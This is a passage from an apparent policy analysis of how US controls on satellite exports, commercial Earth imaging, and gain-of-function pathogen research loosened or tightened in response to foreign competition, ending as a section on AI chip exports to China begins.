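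The departments treated China differently. They warned that even ordinary satellites could give a less experienced country basic military communications, and that its engineers would learn more by working with Americans on a launch than by taking a satellite apart. Simply moving satellites to the Commerce list would also have left a gap in the Tiananmen sanctions, which would still have stopped China from launching American satellites but not foreign satellites with American parts. The departments therefore proposed an explicit policy of refusing such exports.

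The industry didn't resist the embargo on exports to China. The president of the Satellite Industry Association told Congress that its members didn't want the safeguards on those exports weakened. Kevin Wolf, a senior Commerce official during the reform, later said that keeping the embargo was one of the reform's legal conditions. Hoffner thinks the embargo made the reform possible by removing most of the risk. If so, the companies gained easier sales everywhere else by giving up a market they had little hope of regaining.

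President Obama signed the repeal on January 2, 2013. The act restored the president's power to move satellites off the Munitions List, but required officials to refuse exports of those satellites and parts to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. New rules moved most commercial satellites to the Commerce list on November 10, 2014. The 25% allowance now covers American parts in foreign satellites, unless the satellite is going to a country under an American arms embargo. A European satellite with one connector specially designed for it in the United States still needs an American licence to go to China, and American policy is to refuse. The changes therefore did not help buyers who had wanted ITAR-free satellites so that they could use Chinese launches.

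The scope of the reform suggests that foreign competition was an important cause. The Defense Department kept some technologies with civilian uses on the Munitions List, but only if they gave the United States a critical military advantage and came almost exclusively from American suppliers. If foreign companies sold an equivalent, the item could move off the list. A changed view of the risk also mattered. The Section 1248 report found that many satellite technologies had become less critical over the previous 15 years. The two causes are hard to separate, since the technologies had become less critical partly because other countries could make them.

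Hoffner suggests that falling defence spending was a further motive, because the government needed commercial sales to keep its suppliers in business. He cites a 62% cut in the Defense Department's space budget in 2013. The cuts may have helped win support for the new rules, but the campaign for reform was well under way by 2009.

### Fourteen years to repeal a statute

Clinton moved export control of communications satellites to the Commerce Department on his own authority in 1996, and Congress overruled him two years later. Undoing that law took another fourteen years, and writing the new rules took 22 months more. By 2012 the two departments responsible for the satellite control had told Congress that it brought no noticeable security benefit, but they still had to enforce it. By contrast, the administration announced the near-abolition of its encryption controls three months after defending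 them before the Senate.

The statute also prevented officials from moving their effort to where the danger was. It required the government to monitor any launch of an American satellite outside allied countries, at the manufacturer's expense. In Russia, the manufacturer even had to guard the satellite's empty stand after workers had moved the satellite to the rocket. But the law did not require anyone to monitor discussions between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian engine for a new American rocket. The Defense Department could choose to monitor those discussions, but it had to pay for that itself.

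Since 2014 the executive branch has loosened the rules without waiting for Congress. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) dropped its licence requirement for certain spacecraft and related items going to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. In June 2026 it sent the White House another rule on space exports (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB*, 2026). A July 2026 rule change may let some commercial satellites go to the United Arab Emirates under a licence exception, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (*BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*).

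Even so, the executive branch has not always acted quickly when it controlled the rules. Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* traces the 2024 changes to a review that the White House ordered in 2018.

Thales Alenia Space still buys American parts. In April 2026 it called American technology restrictions a risk but "not a showstopper", and said it was spending more than $100 million a year in the United States, according to Space Intel Report.

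## Rules that loosen when foreign rivals catch up: Earth-imaging satellites

Export rules decide who may buy an American satellite, but a company that wants to run its own satellite and sell pictures of the Earth needs an operating licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather agency within the Commerce Department. Since 2020 NOAA has set the terms of these licences largely according to what foreign suppliers already offer, so restrictions loosen as foreign rivals catch up.

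A licence can limit how sharp the pictures are. Operators state this sharpness, or resolution, as a distance, so at half a metre each dot in the picture covers a square of ground half a metre wide. Licences have also barred companies from imaging certain places, restricted night-time pictures and rapid repeat visits, and reserved the best data for the US government. In a crisis, the government can order some companies to stop collecting or releasing pictures of an area for a time, a power known as shutter control.

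Sharp satellite images can reveal secrets about military bases and help an enemy choose targets. The Pentagon also worried about cameras pointed at other satellites, since some American military spacecraft might be disguised as debris, according to Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing*.

### From private bargaining to a public rule

When Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in 1992, no private company had an imaging satellite. Under the licensing system that followed, officials from several departments negotiated the conditions for each application among themselves, and the applicant learned the conditions when the licence arrived. A review could take 120 days, or years for some new kinds of sensor.

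NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the rule that replaced this system, concedes that the old approach worked at first, because American companies were often the only source of such pictures. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. Over the next 14 years, foreign operators launched or planned more than 250 others. American radar satellites could not take pictures finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold data at 0.24 metres. The rule adds that even if NOAA dropped each limit as soon as a foreign company passed it, American companies could do "no better than tied for first place".

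In 2018 President Trump ordered a review of the licensing rules as part of a wider push for space deregulation. The Commerce Department's first draft, in May 2019, sorted satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups by their technical features and would have published the standard license conditions for the first time. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The Space Review's *Sausage making in space* reports that Gil Klinger, who chaired the government's advisory committee on the industry, called the draft "wanting across the board".

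The department adopted a proposal from the advisory committee and several companies to sort satellites by whether someone else already offered similar data. It decided against moving the line between the two existing groups because it would have had to keep moving it, as officials had done with the speed limit for exported computers.

Foreign competition clearly shaped the final rule, which loosens limits on companies roughly as far as foreign suppliers can match them. But competition doesn't explain why the same administration proposed a strict rule in 2019 and a lenient one in 2020, since foreign satellites can't have improved that much in a year. Industry's objections and the president's wish for deregulation explain the reversal better. According to the rule, NOAA cannot prevent the harm that such satellites might cause if foreign suppliers offer the same data. Officials did not conclude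 that the images were less dangerous than they had thought. The Defense Department publicly supported the final version, but it is unclear what the department obtained in the negotiations.

### The three tiers

The rule puts each system in one of three tiers:

| | Who else offers substantially the same data | Conditions on the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | At least one source that NOAA does not license, usually a foreign one | Only the basic conditions that apply to every licence |
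| Tier 2 | Only other companies with NOAA licences | The basic conditions, plus shutter control. The company also needs the owner's consent, and must give five days' notice, before taking detailed pictures of another satellite |
| Tier 3 | Nobody | Everything in tier 2, plus possible temporary conditions written for that system |

NOAA can refuse a licence only if it has specific, credible evidence that the applicant will break the rules, so it cannot refuse one on the grounds that the system's capabilities seem dangerous.

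Data are "substantially the same" if they are market substitutes, meaning that a customer could reasonably buy one instead of the other. Officials compare resolution, the wavelengths recorded, how often the satellite returns, the time of day it passes over, and any limits that a foreign government puts on sales. They consider what the instrument can do, regardless of how the company plans to use it, so an operator that promises to take only 5-metre pictures with a 1-metre camera still has a 1-metre system. The comparison covers only raw or lightly processed data, so a company doesn't move up a tier by combining ordinary pictures.

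The foreign data must also be "available", meaning that someone other than a government can get them readily and consistently. Free images from a foreign government's satellite qualify. India's Cartosat-3, whose images show detail as small as 0.25 metres, did not qualify in 2021 because access to its data was "very constrained".

This test is more commercial than export law's test for foreign availability. NOAA asks whether customers have an alternative, which the rule explicitly distinguishes from whether the two sources' data pose the same security risk. A mapmaker might accept either of two images even if one would be much more useful to an army tracking trucks. The Defense and State departments can raise such security concerns by disputing a system's tier, but only through an official ranked assistant secretary or higher.

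To make its decisions more predictable, NOAA publishes the foreign systems it uses as benchmarks, based on public sources. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021) gave these figures, among others:

| Type of picture | Best available foreign resolution | Best American resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white | 0.40 m (South Korea) | 0.25 m |
| Several colour bands | 0.7 m (Argentina) | 0.81 m |
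| Video | 0.9 m (China) | 0.5 m |
| Short-wave infrared | 20 m (European Space Agency) | 3 m |

A company planning a black-and-white camera could estimate its tier from the first row. If nothing else set its system apart, a 0.5-metre camera would be in tier 1, a 0.3-metre camera in tier 2 and a 0.2-metre camera in tier 3. Radar is harder to compare because a sharp image can also be noisy. NOAA therefore used a measure that combines sharpness and noise, and treated scores within 25% of each other as comparable.

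At the time, NOAA had 61 licences in tier 1, six in tier 2 and 24 in tier 3. Those in tier 1, two-thirds of the total, were exempt from shutter control. A system moves to a lower tier when a foreign supplier catches up, but does not move back if that supplier goes out of business.

### The limit on pictures of Israel

NOAA had already applied the same idea to Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, a 1996 law, bars American companies from releasing pictures of Israel sharper than those available from commercial sources. The 2020 rule adapted its definition of "available" from the one NOAA had used for this law, in effect extending the test to the whole Earth.

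The two tests still differ slightly. The test for Israel counts only commercial sources, so pictures that a foreign government gives away do not affect the limit. The Israel limit also applies to companies in every tier.

In 2018 NOAA set the resolution limit for satellite images of Israel at 2 metres. In 2020 it lowered the limit to 0.4 metres, after finding that twelve companies in eight countries offered sharper images than the old limit allowed, according to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website. The new limit allowed 25 times as many pixels per square metre of ground. Since the change was so large, the old limit had probably lagged well behind the market. Even a limit tied to foreign supply can fall behind if nobody checks what foreign companies sell.

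### Conditions that expire

Satellites in tier 3 have no competitors, so the rule limits how long temporary conditions on them can last. When NOAA puts a system in this tier, the Defense and State departments have 21 days to propose such conditions. Each condition can initially last until one year after the government gets data good enough to judge what the system can do. NOAA can extend it twice, for a year each time. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can ask for more time, and neither can delegate the request.

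The delay is meant to give the government time to learn to protect itself, for example by changing how it hides sensitive activities. In Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions On Remote Sensing Sats* (2020), Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, said that much of the burden had shifted "from commercial operators to the national security community".

The department that wants a condition must show that the risk is specific and compelling, that the condition would work, and that nothing less restrictive would do. But the rule also requires the Commerce Department to accept the Defense or State department's findings on these points as final, although Commerce can still dispute the outcome at a higher level. The expiry date may therefore matter more than the burden of proof, because a condition lapses after the third year unless a cabinet member personally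 intervenes to keep it.

The first conditions reached the three-year limit on July 19, 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them. For certain kinds of imaging, it also cut the restricted area to less than 1% of the Earth's surface. It kept a small number of conditions at the request of the Defense Secretary, who must revalidate them every year, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*.

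Umbra, an American radar company, was among the companies that benefited. Its satellites send out radio pulses and build a picture from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Analysts often want the underlying measurements as well as the finished picture. Umbra could sell those measurements to anyone at a resolution of 25 centimetres, but could sell finer ones only to the US government. Radar resolution varies with the angle between the satellite and the ground, so some collections came out slightly finer than 25 centimetres, and Umbra had to keep them separate.

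Umbra's satellites could resolve about 16 centimetres, but the company had not been allowed to sell images that sharp. It published some on August 7, the day NOAA announced the change. A car 4.5 metres long spans 18 pixels at 25 centimetres and 28 at 16, and the same patch of ground contains about 2.4 times as many pixels at the finer resolution.

NOAA's 2021 list contained no available foreign radar satellite with a resolution close to 16 centimetres, so unless one appeared in the next two years, Umbra's limit ended before a rival had matched it. NOAA had defended the three-year maximum partly by arguing that foreign versions would probably be in development by then, and that a permanent limit would only encourage them. American software companies made a similar argument about encryption and future rivals, but here officials wrote it into the rule in advance.

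A Commerce official told Breaking Defense that the Defense Department had not made a compelling case for keeping the lapsed conditions. The department may have found other ways to protect its secrets, as the rule intended, or the issue may have been too minor to take to the Secretary. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because NOAA did not publish a detailed list of the conditions it removed.

### The least cautious supplier

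The tiers have a real advantage over the old system. A company can estimate its restrictions before it builds a satellite, and it doesn't need to persuade Congress or wait for a new rule when a foreign competitor appears. Officials who want to restrict a tier 3 system have to act by a deadline. The price is that the most permissive foreign seller can decide how much protection remains. Once one foreign company readily sells a certain kind of picture, American companies with similar satellites escape shutter control, however dangerous the pictures are. (Some AI companies' safety policies have competitor clauses that work in a similar way.)

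This makes sense if an adversary can buy whatever the foreign company sells, but less sense if the company would refuse to sell to that adversary or its government would stop the sale at Washington's request. NOAA can consider a foreign government's standing restrictions when it compares data, but it can't know what that government would do in a war.

### Asking instead of ordering: the Iran war

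The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In March the American company Planet Labs began delaying its pictures of the Middle East by 14 days. On April 4 it told customers by email that it would withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). In the email, the company said the government had asked all imagery providers to do this "voluntarily" (Free Press Journal, *Eyes in the sky go dark*). A competitor, Vantor, said the government had not contacted it, but that it was already applying its own limits.

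The government therefore seems to have relied on a request rather than a shutter control order. The 2020 rule may explain why, since an order would not have bound companies in tier 1, but the government could send a request to every company. The government is also the industry's main customer, which makes its requests hard to refuse. It had also used its buying power in 2001, when it bought up pictures of Afghanistan instead of imposing shutter control.

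The request probably did little to keep satellite pictures from Iran. The Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from American companies, and noted that Iran had other sources. In September, American officials said that Iran had obtained sharp pictures from Chinese sources before its missiles killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, according to Ynetnews' *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026). China denied the claim. The restriction also failed to hide damage to American bases. The *Washington Post* used pictures published by Iranian media to identify at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment, and checked most of the pictures against free European ones.

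But some foreign suppliers cooperated. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, reports that by July 13 European export authorities had delayed pictures of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request. The assumption behind tier 1, that the United States cannot control foreign supply, fits China much better than Europe.

Kelevitch also argues that the war taught Gulf governments that others can cut off their access to foreign satellite images. American companies could eventually lose customers as a result, as satellite makers did because of export rules. The United Arab Emirates already has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, built with a Finnish company. It launched the first in 2024, so the American request can't have caused that programme.

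Planet restored its Middle East imagery in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In November the *New York Times* reported new pressure on companies to withhold pictures of conflict zones. The title of Abdel-Ghani's summary of that report, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), suggests a motive other than protecting troops.

The licensing rule has hardly changed. In 2025 NOAA proposed an online application system, which would affect only the paperwork. But the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Supporters want tighter control over what companies sell worldwide. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the Office of Space Commerce, objected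 that China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

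## Rules tied to research funding: experiments on dangerous pathogens

Most American rules on dangerous pathogen research apply only to scientists and institutions that take federal money, whereas a company that sells pictures from an American satellite needs a licence no matter who paid for the satellite. The government loosened the pathogen rules in 2017 but announced tighter ones in 2024, 2025 and 2026, even as American officials were growing more worried about Chinese biotechnology.

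Most of the argument is about gain-of-function research. In policy debates, the phrase means experiments that could make a virus or other pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or infect a new species. Biologists can also use it for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most such changes are harmless. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes that the term arose in policy arguments and is not strictly scientific. Each rule therefore needs its own definition of dangerous research. According to Gounder's *Fauci hearing fact-check*, the definition was rewritten six times in thirteen years.

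Supporters of the research say it shows how viruses evolve and helps scientists design vaccines. Critics say that an escaped virus could start a pandemic and that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions. Virologists reply that safer stand-ins often fail to behave like the real virus, according to Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*.

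### Why the rules follow the money

Grant conditions are easy to impose because applying for a grant is voluntary. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, describes its biosafety guidelines as "a term and condition of award" in a table of proposed changes (NIH, 2026).

Congress can regulate laboratories regardless of who funds them, and it has done so for a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins. Any laboratory that holds one must register with the government. But that law mainly covers who has the listed agents and how securely they keep them. The government has relied almost entirely on funding conditions to govern which experiments scientists should do at all.

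### The recombinant DNA guidelines

The first such conditions date from 1976. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different species, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. NIH turned these into guidelines that banned a few kinds of experiment and required special laboratories for others. It began relaxing them at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

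Foreign competition was one reason the rules loosened. Scientists and companies warned Congress that strict rules would drive research abroad. In 1978, for example, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, which was racing to make human insulin in bacteria, took its work to a British military site because it had no access to an American laboratory that met the strictest containment standard. The historian Susan Wright has argued that such competition drove the relaxation, and that the evidence of safety was narrower than scientists made it sound.

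New evidence also supported relaxing the rules. In 1977 specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Later tests supported this conclusion, and nobody was known to have fallen ill from the experiments. NIH relaxed its rules soon after these findings, which suggests that lower estimates of the risk were the main cause. But the best evidence was about one bacterial strain, and NIH relaxed its rules for many other experiments too. Competition probably made officials more willing to apply the evidence about that strain to other experiments.

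NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes rules that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified human pathogens, while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

### The bird-flu papers and the Dutch export licence

In 2011 two teams announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could pass between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The US government's biosecurity advisers first asked the journals to leave out key details, fearing that someone might use the papers as instructions. They changed their minds in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. The researchers argued that health officials needed the findings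 to recognise dangerous strains in the wild.

Bird-flu researchers meanwhile stopped this kind of work voluntarily. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the halt lasted until January 2013, and the US government released new rules on February 21. When the researchers ended the moratorium, they said that colleagues in the United States or with American grants should wait for the American rules. Foreign laboratories without American grants could therefore resume a few weeks before American ones. That may have hurried US officials a little, but they had issued a first policy on such research in March 2012 and were already working on the next.

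The Dutch government used export controls instead. It told Fouchier that he needed a licence before he could send his revised manuscript to the journal *Science* in Washington. European Union rules require a licence to export technology related to certain pathogens, but they exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. Fouchier believed the exemptions covered his paper, and he objected to officials deciding what a scientist could publish. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012.

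Erasmus MC challenged the requirement in court anyway. A district court sided with the government in 2013. It reasoned that the work had a practical aim, so it was not purely basic research, and that the paper contained more than was already public. In 2015 an appeals court set this ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence. (American judges had likewise left the question of publishing encryption code unsettled.)

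The advantage of an export licence over a funding condition is that it also covers privately funded work. But a licence for knowledge is useful only until someone else publishes the same thing. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, a month before Fouchier's came out, and the Dutch government had no authority over a laboratory in Wisconsin. Refusing Fouchier's licence would have withheld his specific findings, but Kawaoka's paper would still have shown that such a virus was possible.

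### A pause, then review case by case

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. That summer, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for stricter controls, argued that a laboratory accident with an enhanced flu virus could kill people worldwide. Many virologists replied that the pause would delay vaccine research and the tracking of new strains.

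The pause ended in December 2017, during the first Trump administration. Funding could resume, but a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would first weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, defended the change by saying that the research helped scientists develop countermeasures against fast-changing pathogens. A long official study had also concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. Both arguments concern the risks and benefits of the research and do not depend on whether other countries were doing it.

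The new rule loosened oversight more than its text suggested. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. It reviewed so few because the funding agencies decided which projects to refer. Critics' main example is work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH funded during the pause and never referred to the panel afterwards. NIH officials have maintained that this work did not meet the definition of the research they had to stop or refer. An agency that both funds research and applies the definition can thus loosen a rule without changing its text.

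### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

The Biden administration announced stricter rules in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the COVID-19 pandemic and the Wuhan studies prompted the rules, though they were narrower than a proposal from the year before. More experiments would need special review, and research on extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that he gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

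The people who would have to apply the policy were more critical. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Most supported the policy's goals, but they complained of undefined terms, missing federal guidance and extra work without extra money. Some said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". They also feared that risky work would move to places with less oversight, because the policy covered only federally funded research. The participants came by invitation, so the workshop can't show how common these views were.

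The policy never took effect. Britschgi writes that the second Trump administration suspended it in January 2025, but Gillum and colleagues say an executive order rescinded it in May, just before its start date. That order broadened the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, required agencies to suspend such projects, and ended funding for them in "countries of concern" such as China. It also called for a permanent policy within 120 days.

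Reactions to the order varied, even among critics of the research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic, called it a "major step". Other critics wanted an immediate funding ban, which an earlier draft had reportedly contained. Lipsitch supported the order cautiously, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while several other experts thought its vague wording could stop useful, low-risk studies.

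In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, and almost none involved the viruses that had started the controversy. Ebright accused the NIH staff who oversee virology of not reporting their projects. He offered no direct proof, but the list is hard to explain otherwise. He and others could name dozens of studies of flu, SARS and MERS viruses that seemed to fit the definition.

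The White House missed the September 2, 2025 deadline for the permanent policy and an August deadline for rules on companies that make DNA to order. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the DNA policy that eventually appeared. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said the arguments inside NIH were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. Britschgi suggested the responsible officials had other priorities, including AI policy, and Ebright blamed resistance within NIH, but neither mentioned foreign competition.

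The temporary suspension stayed in force after the missed deadline, so the delay kept the 40 projects on hold while projects that nobody had flagged continued. A missed deadline normally loosens a restriction instead.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The White House approved the permanent policy on July 20, 2026, almost eleven months late, and released it eight days later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts research into four groups:

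| Kind of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it does not belong in the first group |
| Research in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad by a listed institution or person | Prohibited |
| Other research abroad that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency has assessed the threat and the institution's safeguards |

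Research falls into the first group if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The seven outcomes are:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
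4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The last item would have ruled out federal money for the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which government scientists helped complete in 2005. The first item also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Some scientists fear these microbes could threaten all life on Earth, while others think a ban is premature.

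Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, writes that the new approach centres on the possible consequences of the research. This definition covers agents that nobody has made yet, so it won't become obsolete as a limit on computer speed does. But it is harder to apply, because a biologist has to predict what an experiment will do and how bad the result could be, whereas a computer maker could calculate whether its product was over the limit.

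The policy doesn't cover purely computational research, even when it produces designs for new agents, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. Anyone who wants federal money to make one of those agents must follow the policy.

### Certificates, audits and a five-year ban

Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work falls into either gain-of-function group, and an official at their institution must certify that the application is accurate. If the work might be in the second group, the scientist and an institutional committee analyse its risks and benefits. A single government-wide review body then gives the funding agency a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work raises no concern. The review body is meant to close a gap in the 2017 system, so that agencies would no longer be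 the only judges of their own projects, a change Bhattacharya also described in the *Wall Street Journal*.

If a funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop the work immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the government may treat one scientist's violation as the employer's. Award terms must also say that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who obtain money dishonestly. The Act also rewards whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf.

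The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue detailed guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay suspended until both exist.

### Objections and the government's reply

Scientists most often complain that the policy is unclear about what it bans. Even Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for over a decade, said its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the line between dangerous and "potential" dangerous research ambiguous.

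The policy's wording supports them. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", while the ban applies when there is "a substantial risk" of it. The policy gives no number for either. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh a study's contribution to new treatments against its possible harm. A lenient reviewer could use this footnote to approve almost any useful study, and a strict one could ignore it. The policy also allows research in the second group after review, yet states that the required safety plan is not a plan for allowing such research.

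Vague wording matters more when the penalty is severe. A hypothetical university that receives $200 million a year in federal life-science grants would lose $1 billion in a five-year ban, so a $1 million project would be a bad bargain if it raised the chance of a ban by more than 0.1 percentage points. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. In a 2026 *Science* report that the Chinese site Huxiu republished in translation, she also points out that scientists do experiments because they don't know the results in advance.

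Others object to a ban in principle. Allen Segal of ASM said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help to detect and treat disease. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. The 2017 panel's record provides a fairly good answer, because a panel can't restrain agencies if it sees only what they choose to send. This supports independent review but doesn't by itself justify a ban.

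The government replies that the ban is narrow. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit medical countermeasures. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. The HHS press release quotes him as saying that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research is beneficial.

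These assurances address the government's intentions, but a university lawyer needs to know which applications are safe to certify. The 40 suspended projects are a bad sign because, besides the tuberculosis work, they included studies of antibodies that didn't use pathogens directly. Good guidance could still settle much of this uncertainty.

### Privately funded work

A company that takes no federal money can still do everything in the first row of the table. The policy "strongly" encourages such a company to adopt similar oversight. It also warns that failing to do so may affect the company's eligibility for federal funds later, which matters little if the company doesn't want them.

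Institutions that take federal life-science money must check all their life-science research, whoever pays for it, and file a yearly report on any privately funded work in the two gain-of-function groups. The government treats these reports as confidential business information where appropriate. The policy urges institutions to stop the dangerous work but does not require it, so a university could continue a banned experiment with a foundation's money as long as it reported the experiment.

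The White House acknowledges this gap in a footnote, which says that stopping all such research requires "additional statutory action". A group of officials will study the options. Members of Congress had introduced several bills by March 2025, according to GAO. One would have denied federal grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function research, and two would have created an independent board to approve funding, so all three still relied on control of federal money.

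### Did foreign rivals matter?

In April 2025 a commission created by Congress warned that China was close to overtaking the United States in biotechnology. A month later the executive order tightened the rules, which should have loosened as China's industry grew if competition had driven them. This only partly contradicts the general pattern, because the commission was mostly worried about medicines, manufacturing and military uses, and few people think a country needs to enhance pathogens to lead in those.

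Opponents of the 2026 policy focused on the next outbreak and said little about China. In its statement, ASM warns that the ban will weaken the country's ability to respond to infectious disease, but it doesn't mention any foreign laboratory that would gain. Scientific freedom was the main concern in the Dutch case, while preparedness has been the main concern in almost every American argument against the rules since 2011.

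The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 did more than either to tighten them. Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had both said that gain-of-function research created the virus in Wuhan. In March 2026 Bhattacharya opened an NIH lecture series with the case for a laboratory origin, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH hosts lecture making the case that COVID-19 came from a Chinese* (2026). The day after the policy's release, Senator Rand Paul told a hearing that funding such research in Wuhan was perhaps "one of the worst public health decisions" in history (*Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul*, 2026). Many scientists still think the virus came from animals. So the tightening reflected both a changed view of the risk and a change of government. Nobody can fully separate the two, because officials came to power partly by holding that view.

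China came up in the argument mainly as a place where accidents happen. The administration responded by refusing to fund research there and asking other governments to end such work too. Kennedy defended the restriction in competitive terms, saying it would keep America "the global leader" in ethical biomedical research.

There is also a structural reason why foreign rivals put less pressure on these rules. In the break-even model, an export ban loses value as the target finds other suppliers, because the ban exists to keep something from the target. A rule against dangerous experiments exists partly to prevent accidents at home. Suppose ten laboratories, five of them American, each have a 0.1% chance per year of releasing a dangerous virus. The total risk is about 1%, and it falls to about 0.5% if the American laboratories stop, even if the other five carry on. Foreign competition undermines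 the rule only if the work moves. If the five American projects restart abroad in laboratories that are twice as accident-prone, the total risk rises to about 1.5%. (These numbers are invented too, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

The rule's dependence on funding worsens the danger the biosafety officers described, because a project can escape the rule by changing its sponsor without leaving the country. There is no good count of how many have done so, but most academic virologists depend on public grants and would struggle to replace them. They also have no export orders to lose, so they have never had as much influence in Washington as computer or satellite makers.

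The provision for urgent cases could still allow a competitiveness argument. Senior officials can ask for a review within 30 days if a study's potential benefits exceed its risks and it is "critical to national security". The policy doesn't specify whether a rival's progress would be enough.

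## Controls a president can reverse alone: AI chips for China

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the United States restricted its sales there. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has tightened and loosened those restrictions several times without needing a vote in Congress.

Developers train and run advanced AI models on thousands of chips working together. McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the restrictions were meant to stop China from assembling that much computing power.

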